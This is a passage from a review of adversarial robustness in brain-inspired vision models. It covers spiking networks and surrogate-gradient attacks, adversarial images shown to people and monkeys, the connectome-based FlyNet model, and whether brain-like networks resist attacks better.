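Thresholding appeared to add 23 points of robustness under the white-box attack but added less than two under the transfer attack, so most of its apparent benefit was gradient masking. Selecting the strongest matches contributed much more. Removing this step lowered accuracy under the more damaging attack by 16 points, to 23.4%, although it also lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 14 points.

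The remaining 39.5% is the best evidence here that competition can still help under an adaptive attack. It is close to the 42% to 46% that Bakiskan and colleagues measured for adversarially trained networks, even though the defence was trained only on clean images. But they attacked those networks with 100 steps and 50 restarts, and their own defence with 20 steps and a single start. No independent group seems to have run an adaptive attack on the defence since.

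Other work on competition leaves the same question open. *Local Competition and Stochasticity for Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning* (2021) made units compete in small groups, with one winner per group, and attributed much of the robustness to choosing the winner at random. As with neural noise, attacks on such a network need to average gradients over many random draws. *ConwayNet* (2026) added lateral inhibition to several kinds of network and reported gains of at least ten points on noisy images for a shallow convolutional network. However, noise is a much weaker test than an optimised attack.

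### Spikes and substitute gradients

In a spiking network, each neuron has a membrane potential that rises with its input and leaks away over time. When the potential crosses a threshold, the neuron sends a spike and resets. Suppose the threshold is 1 and a small change to the image raises a neuron's potential from 0.90 to 0.95. The neuron is silent in both cases, although a slightly larger change would have produced a spike. The true gradient of the neuron's output with respect to its potential is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it doesn't exist.

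Training has the same difficulty, so researchers replace the gradient of the spike with that of a smooth curve, known as a surrogate gradient. A common choice is

g(x) = α / (2 · [1 + (παx/2)²])

where x is the distance of the potential from the threshold and α sets how sharp the curve is. A sharp curve resembles a real spike more closely but vanishes faster. At a distance of 1, the substitute gradient is 0.092 with α = 2 and only 0.010 with α = 20. These factors multiply from layer to layer, so an attack that uses a curve of the wrong width may receive almost no signal.

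Early claims of robustness should therefore be treated with caution. *Attacking the Spike* (2022) cites a 2020 paper whose title attributes "inherent adversarial robustness" to deep spiking networks. Yet in *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2026), an ordinary spiking network kept only 5.92% accuracy under a one-step attack. *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) found that undefended SEW-ResNets, a family of spiking networks, appeared about as robust as several networks with specific defences. It suggests that gradients with many zeros had weakened the attacks.

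Many tests also reuse the surrogate from training. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) warns that this can give a false sense of security, and its attack tries several surrogates until one succeeds. In *Rate Gradient Approximation Attack Threats Deep Spiking Neural Networks*, Bu and colleagues (2023) instead computed gradients from neurons' average firing rates and concluded that networks of standard spiking neurons are not secure enough.

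### How far accuracy fell

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, fitted the surrogate to each neuron, timestep and image. Their attack tracks how far a neuron's potential usually is from the threshold and sets α in inverse proportion to that distance, so neurons far from the threshold get a curve wide enough to provide a signal, and those near it get a sharper, more accurate one. They combined this with a version of PGD that adapts the step size for each pixel and uses momentum, which carries over part of the previous steps.

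All the networks had undergone some form of adversarial training. Wang and colleagues report attack success rates, so the last column below estimates robust accuracy, assuming these rates count only images the network originally classified correctly. The standard attack is AutoPGD with the surrogate gradient used in training, and the perturbation budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10. PSN is a type of spiking neuron without a fixed threshold or reset, and TRADES is a variant of adversarial training.

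| Network | Unaltered images | Success, standard attack | Success, new attack | Estimated robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard neurons | 78.7% | 75.4% | 88.4% | 19% → 9% |
| Standard neurons, TRADES | 81.1% | 66.3% | 79.6% | 27% → 17% |
| Standard neurons, sparse-gradient penalty | 77.9% | 60.8% | 77.0% | 31% → 18% |
| PSN neurons | 77.4% | 78.5% | 98.6% | 17% → 1% |

The new attack thus removed between about 40% and over 90% of the robust accuracy that remained under the standard one. The exception was a network that encodes the image as random spikes, on which the new attack succeeded slightly less often than an older one (62.8% compared with 63.6%). Wang and colleagues conclude that researchers had significantly overestimated the robustness of spiking networks. The new figures are still upper bounds on robustness, since the attack's success rates were rising slightly after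 1,000 steps.

The study also shows that testing with a short attack can easily give misleading results. Bu and colleagues had found their firing-rate attack stronger than the standard one, but over 100 steps it succeeded on only 63.9% of images for the first network in the table. Wang and colleagues suspect that earlier comparisons, which used ten steps, favoured attacks that merely started faster.

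Some newer defences have not yet been tested against this attack. *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* reduces the number of neurons near the threshold by 40%, because a small change can easily flip those neurons. But moving neurons away from the threshold also shrinks the surrogate gradient, much as Nayebi and Ganguli's penalty shrank the gradients of saturated units. The paper reports sparser gradients. *MPD-SGR* (2025) regularises the surrogate gradient according to the distribution of membrane potentials, so an attack that reused the same surrogate would be a weak test of it. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning* (2025) found gradient masking in networks whose layers learn from local signals, and computed the attack on a surrogate model instead.

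None of these results shows a benefit from spikes alone that survives an adaptive attack. Wang and colleagues tested only adversarially trained networks, so the training may account for the remaining robustness. Spikes may even make that training less effective. Adversarial training usually uses five to ten PGD steps with the standard surrogate, and Wang and colleagues argue that such weak attacks severely compromise the training. They estimated robust accuracies of 1% to 18%, well below the 42% to 46% that Bakiskan and colleagues measured for ordinary adversarially trained networks at the same budget, though the architectures differed.

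## Adversarial attacks on people, monkeys and a fly model

The case for copying human vision is that people correctly identify images made to fool classifiers. Since 2018 several groups have aimed attacks at biological vision. They have changed people's answers, altered the activity of neurons in monkeys and fooled a simulated network with the wiring of a fly's visual system. Only the simulation gave them gradients to follow. For people and monkeys, they computed each perturbation on an artificial network that stood in for the brain, then showed them the resulting image.

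### Four experiments on people

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) flashed adversarially altered photographs so briefly that people could not be sure what they had seen (*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*). Zhou and Firestone (2019) let people look at adversarial images for as long as they liked and asked them to guess a classifier's answer (*Humans can decipher adversarial images*). Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) asked people which of two nearly identical pictures looked more like, say, a cat (*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*). Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) asked people to name the animal in pictures altered with the help of an adversarially trained network (*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*).

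| Task | Exposure | Budget | Chance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify a flashed picture | 63 or 71 ms, then a mask | 32/255 (L-infinity) | 50% | Errors rose by 4 to 9 points |
| Guess the classifier's label | Unlimited | None fixed | 50% | 74% correct guesses |
| Choose the more cat-like picture | Unlimited | 2/255 to 16/255 (L-infinity) | 50% | 52% chose as intended at 2/255 |
| Name the animal | 200 ms | 30 (L2) | 11% | 60% named the attacker's choice |

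Elsayed and colleagues built perturbations that fooled ten networks at once, because such perturbations transfer better to other systems. They added a layer to the front of each network that blurred the image towards its edges, as the eye does. They then showed 38 people pictures such as a cat that the networks classified as a dog. High-contrast patterns followed each picture for 200 milliseconds, which cut short further processing, and people had to answer "cat" or "dog".

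A perturbation of 32/255 is easy to see and might cause errors just by degrading the picture, so the researchers also tested the same perturbation turned upside down. The flipped version changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images, while the attacks themselves succeeded on 57% to 89%. People also made more errors when the perturbation was the right way up. The estimate of 4 to 9 percentage points comes from Veerabadran and colleagues, who describe an experiment with the same design and number of participants. Of the 35 people who sorted cats from dogs, 22 did worse with the upright perturbation than with the flipped one.

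In another test, people had to choose between two wrong answers. For example, they might see an aeroplane, altered by 40/255 towards "dog", and have to call it a cat or a dog. They chose the intended animal more often than chance, so the perturbation biased their choices towards a particular class. The effect was clear only when people answered quickly.

Viewers without a time limit generally still saw the original object. Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations. Feedback and sideways connections, which take time to act, may make people more robust. Or people with time to look may be just as vulnerable, but to perturbations that can't be found using networks that lack these connections. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, and only the first would give engineers a mechanism to copy.

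### A slight bias is not a confident error

In their first experiment, Zhou and Firestone showed people mostly abstract patterns that a classifier had confidently labelled, such as a round golden blob labelled "bagel". People chose between that label and a random one. When the alternative was instead the classifier's second choice, such as "pretzel", 91% of people still agreed with its first choice more often than chance. With 48 labels on the screen, 88% did. Five further experiments gave broadly similar results with other images, including static-like patterns, altered handwritten digits and photographs with a small patch of noise in one corner.

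People can guess what a machine would answer without making the same mistake themselves. Zhou and Firestone point out that a cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one, and that a classifier's output can't capture this difference. Most of their images were also visibly strange, and they doubted that anyone could decipher the faint changes to every pixel used in most robustness research.

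Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that agreement between people and classifiers was weak and highly variable. It fell to near chance when they controlled which images and labels people saw. They attributed the remaining agreement to educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour.

Veerabadran and colleagues tested the smaller budgets that are usual in machine learning. In one experiment, they showed people two versions of the same photograph, for example of an omelette, with one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". People asked which picture was more cat-like tended to choose the first, and people asked which was more truck-like tended to choose the second. Since the pair was the same for both questions, general damage to the picture can't explain the choices. Averaged over budgets from 2/255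 to 16/255, about 390 people chose the picture the attacker intended 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance.

At 2/255 the figure was 52%. If a person responds to the perturbation on some trials and guesses on the rest, this corresponds to responding on 4% of trials. A network that was not used to make the perturbations chose as intended 85.3% of the time, which corresponds to 71%. When people had to classify a single altered picture, they made relatively few errors even at 16/255. Human vision evidently picks up something from these perturbations, but they rarely make people mistake one object for another, such as the omelette for a cat. A classifier under attack, by contrast, gives a wrong answer with high confidence even though it can choose among all its classes.

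The shared sensitivity doesn't seem to depend on brain-like wiring either. When people directly compared altered pictures from a transformer and a convolutional network, they found the transformer's more convincing, although its design isn't based on the visual cortex. Veerabadran and colleagues think people and networks respond to the same subtle statistics of natural images.

### Perturbations made with robust models

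The fourth experiment produced much larger effects. Gaziv and colleagues used a ResNet50 that had undergone adversarial training with an L2 budget of 3, and computed perturbations ten times that size. The 119 participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second, with no mask, and chose among nine kinds of animal. About 90% of their answers no longer matched the original animal. When the researchers targeted a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time. Equally large perturbations made with an ordinary ResNet50 had almost no effect, and blending in a photograph of the intended animal had almost none either. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds gave similar results, so the errors didn't depend on a brief glimpse.

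People did report the wrong animal here, but the altered picture may no longer have shown the right one. An L2 budget of 30, spread evenly over the image, changes every value by about 20/255 and is a little under a quarter of the typical distance between two unrelated ImageNet photographs. A year earlier, Guo, Lee and colleagues, a group that included two of the same researchers, had noted that above an L2 length of about 20 an attacker can fool people by pasting another object into the picture. The blending test shows that the network's changes were far more efficient than fading in a second photograph, but not that the altered picture still deserved its old label.

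Elsayed and colleagues treated the answers of viewers with unlimited time as correct for their own images, which works only if a longer look restores the original answer. They foresaw that anyone who fooled people without a time limit would need a better standard than human labels, and it is hard to think of one for a photograph. If most viewers now see a frog instead of a dog, human vision may be at fault, or the picture may have become a reasonable picture of a frog. Either way, some changes of this size alter people's answers, although earlier tests with only random changes and perturbations from ordinary networks had suggested otherwise.

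Gaziv and colleagues also made an unusually fair comparison with machines by testing the same pictures on a second, separately trained network, so that neither the people nor this network had supplied the gradients. People needed perturbations about twice as large as the second network did for the same rate of disruption. This factor may still overstate people's advantage, because the two networks had the same architecture and training images, which makes transfer between them easier.

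### Attacking neurons through a stand-in

Guo and colleagues looked inside the brain. They recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's IT cortex, where each electrode picks up a few neighbouring neurons. For each site i they wanted to know how far a perturbation of limited L2 length could move its response r:

sᵢ(ε) = average over images x of [ maximum over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of |rᵢ(x) − rᵢ(x + δ)| ] / σᵢ

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of the site's responses to many ordinary photographs. Suppose that this is 40 spikes per second at some site, and that the worst perturbation typically raises or lowers the response by 60. The sensitivity is then 1.5. Dividing by σ makes it possible to compare neurons with artificial units, whose activity has no natural scale.

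Finding the maximum requires a gradient, which no electrode can supply. The researchers therefore took an adversarially trained ResNet50, gave it one output per site, and improved it from day to day:

1. They ran PGD on the network to find, for each site, the perturbation that should change its response most.
2. They showed the monkey the original and altered images for 100 milliseconds each and counted the spikes.
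3. They trained the network on those counts and used the improved version for the next day's images.

This went on for six days. Between the second day and the sixth, the network's training data grew from 20,000 samples to 100,000, and perturbations with an L2 length of 1 became 2.7 times as effective. A perturbation of that length changes an image less than turning one black pixel white. People trying to tell images altered this way from the originals were right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

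For budgets from 1 to 10, the IT sites were about a tenth as sensitive as units in the last layer before the classifier of an ordinary ResNet50. This fits the usual belief that primate vision is more robust than artificial networks. But units in the corresponding layer of two adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive than the IT sites.

The attacks could also reverse a site's apparent preference. On average, the sites fired 216 spikes per second for images from their preferred category. A perturbation with an L2 norm of about 4 raised the response to images from the least preferred category to the same level, and one of 10 raised it to 310. The altered images usually didn't look like the preferred category, so a site that seems to detect one kind of object may be responding to something else.

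Guo and colleagues took some care not to exaggerate the neurons' sensitivity. Absolute differences would have counted neural noise as sensitivity, so they counted a change as positive only if it went in the direction that the previous day's network had predicted, and as negative otherwise. The artificial units faced a full white-box attack with 100 random starts, while the attacks on the neurons relied on a model of them. A better model could only have produced larger effects, so any error in the model makes the neurons look more robust than they are.

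The recordings set a lower bound on how sensitive these sites are, but no upper bound. They also come from only 21 sites and measure single responses rather than the monkey's decisions.

### How behaviour could be robust when neurons are not

Guo and colleagues call their result an apparent paradox, since people seem robust although the neurons that support recognition are not. People may be less robust than they seem, as the later experiment with animal pictures suggests for larger image changes. Or the brain may correct the errors by combining signals from many neurons.

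A hypothetical example shows how combining responses from many sites could help. Suppose the brain tells dogs from cats by adding up the responses of 1,000 sites, each of which responds 0.2 standard deviations more to dogs. The totals for dogs and cats then differ by 200, and the decision boundary lies 100 from each. An attack that moves only one site, by a full standard deviation, shifts the total by 1. It could reverse that site's preference without changing the decision.

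An attacker who knew about the total would target it instead. Moving every site by 0.1 in the wrong direction would shift the total by 100 and reach the boundary. Whether a small perturbation can do this depends on how much the sites' weak points overlap, which attacks on one site at a time don't measure. In artificial classifiers too, the sensitivity of single units can differ from that of the decision, so equal sensitivity in single units doesn't establish that a monkey and an adversarially trained network are equally easy to fool.

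Some behavioural evidence comes from Yuan and colleagues (2020), who, as Veerabadran and colleagues recount, fitted a network to face-selective neurons in monkey IT and used it to alter images. Both monkeys and people shifted their answers in the predicted direction. However, Guo and colleagues put the L2 norm of those changes at 21 to 43, which is large enough for anyone to see. *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) reports a more direct link between neurons and choices. Model-guided electrical stimulation of high-level visual cortex changed what two monkeys reported in a recognition task. This shows that activity in this part of the brain affects decisions, but stimulation can produce patterns of activity that no small change to an image would.

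### Steering groups of neurons

Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, came closer to attacking a population of neurons. They recorded groups of about ten IT sites in three monkeys and again fitted an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to the responses. Overnight, they computed image perturbations that should push the group's activity in a chosen direction, for example by raising one site's response while keeping the others unchanged. The next day they showed the altered images to the same monkey.

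The responses moved by an average of 2.7 standard deviations in the intended direction, a large effect given that four standard deviations cover nearly all of a site's normal range. This shift was 2.6 times the size of the unintended changes in other directions. Averaging over images cancelled some of those unintended changes and raised the ratio to 4.9. The network had predicted stronger and cleaner effects than the monkeys showed.

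The perturbations were nearly imperceptible to the researchers, who suggest that the neural code may be degenerate, meaning that many different states of IT correspond to the same perception. That would resolve the paradox, because an attacker could push neurons a long way without changing what the animal sees. But the researchers did not test what anyone perceived. Their method also set no limit on the size of the perturbation, so the results can't be compared directly with those for budgets of 1 to 10. The neurons they kept steady were the few they had recorded, out of roughly ten million in IT.

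The network also predicted that no single perturbation would work on every image. The researchers imitated eye movements by showing eight crops of a scene in quick succession, each with its own perturbation. The effect was almost as strong as with separate images. Outside the laboratory, an attacker would have to know where the viewer was about to look and calculate the perturbation before they looked there.

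### Good predictions and poor attacks

Whether the stand-in model is adversarially trained matters a great deal. In *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Lo and colleagues (2025) proposed comparing models of IT by how well they control its neurons, not only by how well they predict them. An ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially robust one predicted responses to natural images almost equally well, but the robust one gave far better control. Images made with it moved the neurons' firing precisely from level to level.

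Prince, Wang and colleagues extended the comparison in *Parametric neural control differentiates top neural network models of primate visual cortex* (2026). *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* summarises three of the group's findings. A model that predicts neural responses well may still fail to control them. Models that fail at control tend to add fine patterns to images, and neurons respond only weakly to these patterns. Some of these models can still predict which images made by other models will control the neurons.

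The same paper explains the findings with linear regression, and a toy case shows how this can happen. Suppose images have one coarse feature, with a standard deviation of 10, and one fine feature, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A neuron responds only to the coarse one, so its true weights are (1, 0), but a fitted model has the weights (1, 5). On natural images the mistaken weight adds an error of only 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 to a signal of 10, and the model explains more than 99% of the variation. Now use the model to design a perturbation of length 1. Its gradient points mostly along the fine feature:

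(1, 5)/√26 ≈ (0.20, 0.98)

The faulty model predicts a change of 5.1 in the neuron's response, but the actual change is 0.20. It correctly predicts the effect of a purely coarse perturbation generated by another model.

This affects how to interpret the older evidence that people are robust to adversarial examples. A model can predict brain activity well and still be poor at generating perturbations that affect the brain. When a perturbation made with an ordinary network doesn't affect people, most of the allowed change may have gone into patterns that the visual system barely registers.

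*Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) describes images designed with networks that also reliably raised functional MRI responses in targeted areas of the human brain. These images were entirely new rather than slightly altered versions of existing ones. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) describes changes to photographs that are predicted to alter people's brain responses. The changes computed with robust models transferred well to other models and were interpretable to a viewer, but they still need to be tested on people.

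### A network wired like a fly

FlyNet is a simulation that researchers can use as a stand-in for the fruit fly's visual system. It is built on that system's connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses between them, and has 45,669 neurons and 1.51 million connections. The connectome fixes which neurons connect and how many synapses they share, which leaves only 734 values to learn, such as how quickly each type of neuron reacts. FlyNet learned to estimate motion in films, and its neurons came to respond much as real fly neurons do in experiments.

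Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model*, had FlyNet judge whether an approaching object would hit the fly or miss. They trained a small decoder to read the answer from FlyNet's motion-sensitive neurons. The attacker could change the object's surface texture, which the program rendered correctly as the object came closer. Every step was differentiable, so this was a true white-box attack.

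FlyNet performed well under flicker, fog and random noise, but failed under optimised textures. The researchers compared it with two networks that had the same kinds of neuron and dynamics but lacked the fly's detailed wiring. One learned its own connections between the same cell types. The other started from that learned network and kept only as many connections as the fly has. They scored robustness as the average accuracy over the range of attack budgets.

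| Network | Connections | Learned values | PGD, L2 | PGD, L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlyNet | 1.51 million | 734 | 0.379 | 0.569 |
| Own connections | 7.51 million | 11,593 | 0.537 | 0.658 |
| Own connections, pruned | 1.51 million | 1.51 million | 0.616 | 0.675 |

The two networks without the fly's wiring were more robust than FlyNet on almost every test. The exceptions included flicker, on which the pruned network did worse than FlyNet. FlyNet needed about a quarter of the computation of the denser network, but so did the pruned network, so the reduction came from having few connections rather than from the fly's arrangement of them.

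The comparison has weaknesses. It used only one trained network for each design, and the pruned one had about two thousand times as many trainable parameters as FlyNet. The budgets apply to the texture before the program converts it to brightness, so they aren't comparable with a budget such as 8/255. The researchers also had to combine two trained copies of FlyNet, because neither had the right preferences in all its motion-sensitive neurons. Still, if the fly's wiring gave general protection against optimised attacks, it should have appeared here.

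### The reverse-phi illusion

Garcia-Duran and colleagues then worked out why the textures succeeded, and found a link to the reverse-phi illusion. If a moving pattern swaps light and dark between frames, people, macaques and flies see it move backwards, and the flies turn the wrong way in response. When the researchers reversed the contrast of an approaching object, FlyNet's estimated probability of a collision dropped sharply at each reversal and then recovered.

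A classic account of motion detection, the Hassenstein–Reichardt correlator, explains the illusion. The detector compares the brightness at one point with the brightness at a neighbouring point a moment later. It then makes the same comparison in the opposite direction and subtracts. For an approaching object, whose edges spread outwards, the researchers used pairs of neighbours along lines from the centre of view:

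g(τ) = average of [ Cᵢ(t − τ) · Cⱼ(t) − Cⱼ(t − τ) · Cᵢ(t) ]

In this formula, i is the inner point of a pair and j is the outer one. C is the brightness at a point minus the average over the whole view, t is the time, and τ is the delay, here 80 milliseconds. The formula averages over all pairs and times. A positive g indicates expansion and a negative g indicates contraction.

Suppose a bright spot (C = 1) moves from the inner point to the outer one in 80 milliseconds, and C is 0 at whichever point is empty. The first product is 1 × 1 and the second is 0 × 0, so g is 1, which indicates an approaching object. If the spot turns dark on the way, C is −1 when it arrives. The first product is then 1 × (−1), so g is −1 and the detector registers the opposite direction, even though the motion is the same.

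The adversarial textures had pushed g below zero, to values close to those of the illusion. To check that this was enough to cause the failure, the researchers designed textures to minimise g alone, without using FlyNet. The estimated probability of a collision fell to about 0.3 with these textures, but stayed above 0.8 with textures that maximised g. The researchers also ruled out the explanation that FlyNet fails on any unfamiliar surface. Starting from an adversarial texture, they found a nearby one that was just as unlike the training textures but restored the right answer.

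The similarity between the two failures is less striking in the neurons' responses. Across all 5,768 motion-sensitive neurons, responses to the illusion correlated at 0.874 with responses to the adversarial texture, 0.864 with responses to the restored texture and 0.834 with responses to the original. These differences were statistically reliable but small, so the experiment with g is better evidence for a shared cause.

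No one appears to have shown these textures to a living fly, and the researchers offer them as predictions to test. The decoder that made the final decision was an artificial network, and FlyNet leaves out the neurons that relay collision warnings to the fly's escape circuits. But the illusion fools real flies, which makes it plausible that the textures exploit a weakness in the animal and not just in the simulation.

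### The worst case for a living brain

Nobody can compute gradients through a living brain, so every attack on a person or a monkey has been a transfer attack from a model. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one could mean either that the brain is robust or that the model is wrong.

A simulation by Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues suggests how inaccurate a stand-in model's predictions can be. They treated units from their own network as a "digital monkey", so the stand-in was correct except for the final mapping to the recorded sites, which they had to fit from responses as they would in a real animal. Even when they fitted the mapping to as many images as ImageNet contains, the ratio of intended to unintended effects was five times lower than the stand-in predicted. With a real monkey, they fitted the mapping to about 10,000 images, and the rest of the model was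 only an approximation. Models of people's judgements also have faults. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) argues that a robust network may still sort images differently from people.

Guo and colleagues propose extending their approach from neurons to behaviour. Experimenters would attack a model of human choices, collect people's answers, refit the model and repeat. This would be slow, because each trial yields one noisy answer instead of 21 responses at once. It would also only tighten the bound, since a better model might find smaller perturbations that work.

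Theory gives some reason to expect that they exist. Veerabadran and colleagues cite an argument by Ford and colleagues that any classifier, human or machine, that makes errors on randomly noisy images must also have adversarial examples, because images have so many dimensions. The calculation resembles the one behind randomised smoothing. Add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every value in a photograph, and suppose that a person would consistently misclassify 1% of the resulting images. In a normal distribution, the most extreme 1% on one side begins 2.33 standard deviations from the middle. The misclassified images are as far as possible from the others when a flat boundary separates them, and even then at least half of all the noisy images lie within an L2 distance of

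2.33 × 0.1 ≈ 0.23

of one that the person gets wrong. That is less than a seventh of the change from one black pixel to a white one. The result applies to images that are already noisy, not to clean photographs, and it treats a person's answer as a fixed function of the image. It also gives no method for finding the perturbation.

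## Whether brain-like models are more robust, and robust models more brain-like

Besides testing people and animals, researchers can measure how closely an artificial network resembles a brain. If brains owe their robustness to the way they represent images, networks with more brain-like activity should be harder to fool. Researchers can separately test whether networks made robust, usually by adversarial training, become more brain-like as a side effect.

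### V1 predictivity and weak attacks

The idea for VOneNet came from a correlation between how well networks predict V1 activity and how well they withstand adversarial attacks. Before building it, Dapello and colleagues measured how well the internal activity of each of 30 ImageNet-trained convolutional networks predicted the responses of 102 neurons in macaque V1 to 450 images of textures and noise. They then attacked the networks using PGD, with perturbations limited to very small sizes, such as 1/1020 in L-infinity.

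Among the 30 networks, those that predicted V1 better also kept more accuracy under attack. The correlation was 0.85, so V1 predictivity accounted for about 72% of the variation in accuracy. Three of the networks were adversarially trained. These attacks hardly affected them, and they predicted V1 better than any of the others. Without them the correlation was still 0.73, which accounts for about 53% of the variation. Dividing each network's accuracy under attack by its accuracy on unaltered images raised the full correlation to 0.94, so the relationship wasn't simply a result of some networks being better classifiers overall.

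With budgets four times as large, the correlation over all 30 networks was still 0.82. But the ordinary networks had little accuracy left at those budgets, so the three adversarially trained ones probably account for much of the correlation.

VOneNet suggests that a good match to V1 isn't enough for robustness. Its simulated V1 explained 37.5% of the variance in the neurons' responses, in the middle of the range for the adversarially trained networks. But its accuracy is close to chance at a perturbation budget of 4/255, where adversarially trained networks are much more accurate.

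### A survey of 118 models

Hoak and colleagues looked for the same relationship in a larger and more varied set of 118 models from Brain-Score, a public platform that compares vision models with brains and behaviour. They related the models' scores on 106 benchmarks to their accuracy under AutoAttack. The neural benchmarks compare a model's activity with recordings from V1, V2, V4 and IT. The behavioural ones test whether it makes the same choices as people or monkeys, and the engineering ones mostly measure its accuracy on distorted or unusual images. The attack budgets ranged from 0.25/255 (equal to the earlier study's 1/1020) to 1/255.

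A model's average neural score explained at most 13% of the variation in robust accuracy, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.36. The average behavioural score explained 7.1%, and only at the smallest budget. The average engineering score explained the most, up to 27%, but its correlation was not statistically significant at a budget of 1/255.

An average over neural benchmarks may be a poor summary of how brain-like a model is. *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?* (Ahlert, Klein and colleagues, 2024) compared 69 measures of similarity to brains and behaviour across 80 models on the same platform. Correlations between pairs of measures averaged only 0.198. The two models with the best overall scores ranked 71st and 75th on the neural benchmarks, because behavioural scores vary more and so dominate the overall average. Hoak and colleagues avoided this problem by averaging each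 group of benchmarks separately, but the benchmarks within a group can still measure different things.

Some individual benchmarks predicted robustness much better than the averages did, even at 1/255. Hoak and colleagues describe these benchmarks as measuring a preference for texture, which is misleading because two of them measure how well a model predicts the responses of V1 and V2 neurons to pictures of textures. A model could score highly on these two without using texture to classify objects.

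The others use pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin, and score models higher if they answer "cat". A positive correlation therefore means that robust models tend to classify by shape rather than texture.

With 106 benchmarks to search, some will look like good predictors of robustness by chance. This is less of a concern for the V1 benchmark, because Dapello and colleagues had already found the correlation using V1 responses to similar images. The larger survey therefore supports their result, though the two studies share some networks. It gives much less support to the broader idea that overall resemblance to the brain correlates with robustness.

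### Correlation and cause

The models in these surveys differ in architecture, training images, data augmentation and accuracy. Adversarial training makes a network robust and also improves its match to V1, so a collection that mixes adversarially trained and ordinary networks would show a correlation between robustness and V1 match even if matching V1 did nothing for robustness. Dapello and colleagues removed the adversarially trained networks, which deals with that common cause but not with others, such as greater sensitivity to coarse patterns than to fine ones.

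A better test changes one property and checks whether robustness follows. Such a test exists for shape. Training on photographs repainted in different artistic styles makes networks rely less on texture, because the texture no longer reveals the class. But when Dapello and colleagues tested a ResNet50 trained on such images and on noise, it was hardly more accurate under white-box attack than an ordinary ResNet50. Relying more on shape evidently doesn't make a model robust by itself, although robust models tend to rely more on shape.

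In the closest test for V1, Dapello and colleagues replaced VOneNet's measured filter settings with uniform ones, which did not reduce accuracy under attack. Filter settings can matter a great deal for predicting V1. A bank of Gabor filters with settings from an earlier study explained only 29.6% of the variance. Together, these results suggest that a front end could become a worse model of V1 without becoming easier to attack, but Dapello and colleagues don't report how well the uniform filters predicted V1. Training on brain recordings is a more direct intervention and improved robustness, but the experiments did not show whether the training target had to come from a brain.

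### What robust training does to the match with V1

The evidence that robust networks are more brain-like is strongest for V1. Some of it comes from the three adversarially trained networks in the 2020 study. In *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum, spatial frequency*, Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022) also found that more robust networks predicted V1 better and matched it in how variation is spread across its neurons.

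To measure that spread, researchers find the pattern of activity that varies most from image to image, then the next most variable pattern, and so on. In many neural populations, the variance of the nth pattern falls roughly as

variance ∝ n^(−α)

The tenth pattern has a tenth of the variance of the first when α = 1, but almost a third when α = 0.5, so much more of the activity lies in minor patterns at the lower value. In theory, a population with a low α can respond very differently to two almost identical images, and values just above 1 should make it less sensitive to small changes. Kong and colleagues found values of at least 1 in the V1 of mice and macaques.

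This is a plausible link between robustness and the brain, but V1 is an early stage of vision, so a network can process edges much as a monkey does and still recognise objects differently.

### Metamers of robust networks

Most tests of resemblance examine which changes to an input alter a network's responses. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) instead examined which changes leave the responses the same. Two different images are metamers for a model if they produce the same activity at some stage. For example, if a model recorded only average brightness, a plain grey square would be a metamer of any photograph with the same average.

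To make a metamer, the researchers took a photograph x and started from random noise x′. They then used gradient descent on the pixels to reduce

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖

where f is the activity at the chosen stage. Once the activity there matches, every later stage matches too, so the model gives both images the same label. People then saw the metamer and chose one of 16 categories. If the model ignores only what human vision also ignores when it recognises objects, people should name the object correctly.

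Metamers from the early stages of ten ordinary networks looked like the original photographs, but many from the last stages looked like noise, and people's answers were close to chance. Three of the first five networks tested had been among the top four on a benchmark for predicting neural responses.

Adversarial training made the metamers much easier to recognise, though people still could not recognise many of those from the networks' late stages. Training with random perturbations of the same size did not help, nor did training on repainted images. Adversarial training brought a similar improvement in networks that recognise speech.

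However, greater robustness did not in itself make metamers more recognisable. Across 26 vision models, the correlation between robustness and recognisability was 0.73, but most of it came from the difference between adversarially trained models and the rest. In a separate set of 25 adversarially trained models, which varied widely on both measures, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Adversarial training therefore makes metamers more recognisable through some effect other than robustness itself.

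A comparison of two modified AlexNets supports the same conclusion. One had VOneNet's front end, which simulates V1. The other, LowpassAlexNet, blurred its internal signals before each reduction in resolution, a standard precaution in signal processing that prevents fine patterns from turning into false coarse ones. The two were about equally robust, but LowpassAlexNet's metamers were much more recognisable to people, which means its invariances were more human-like.

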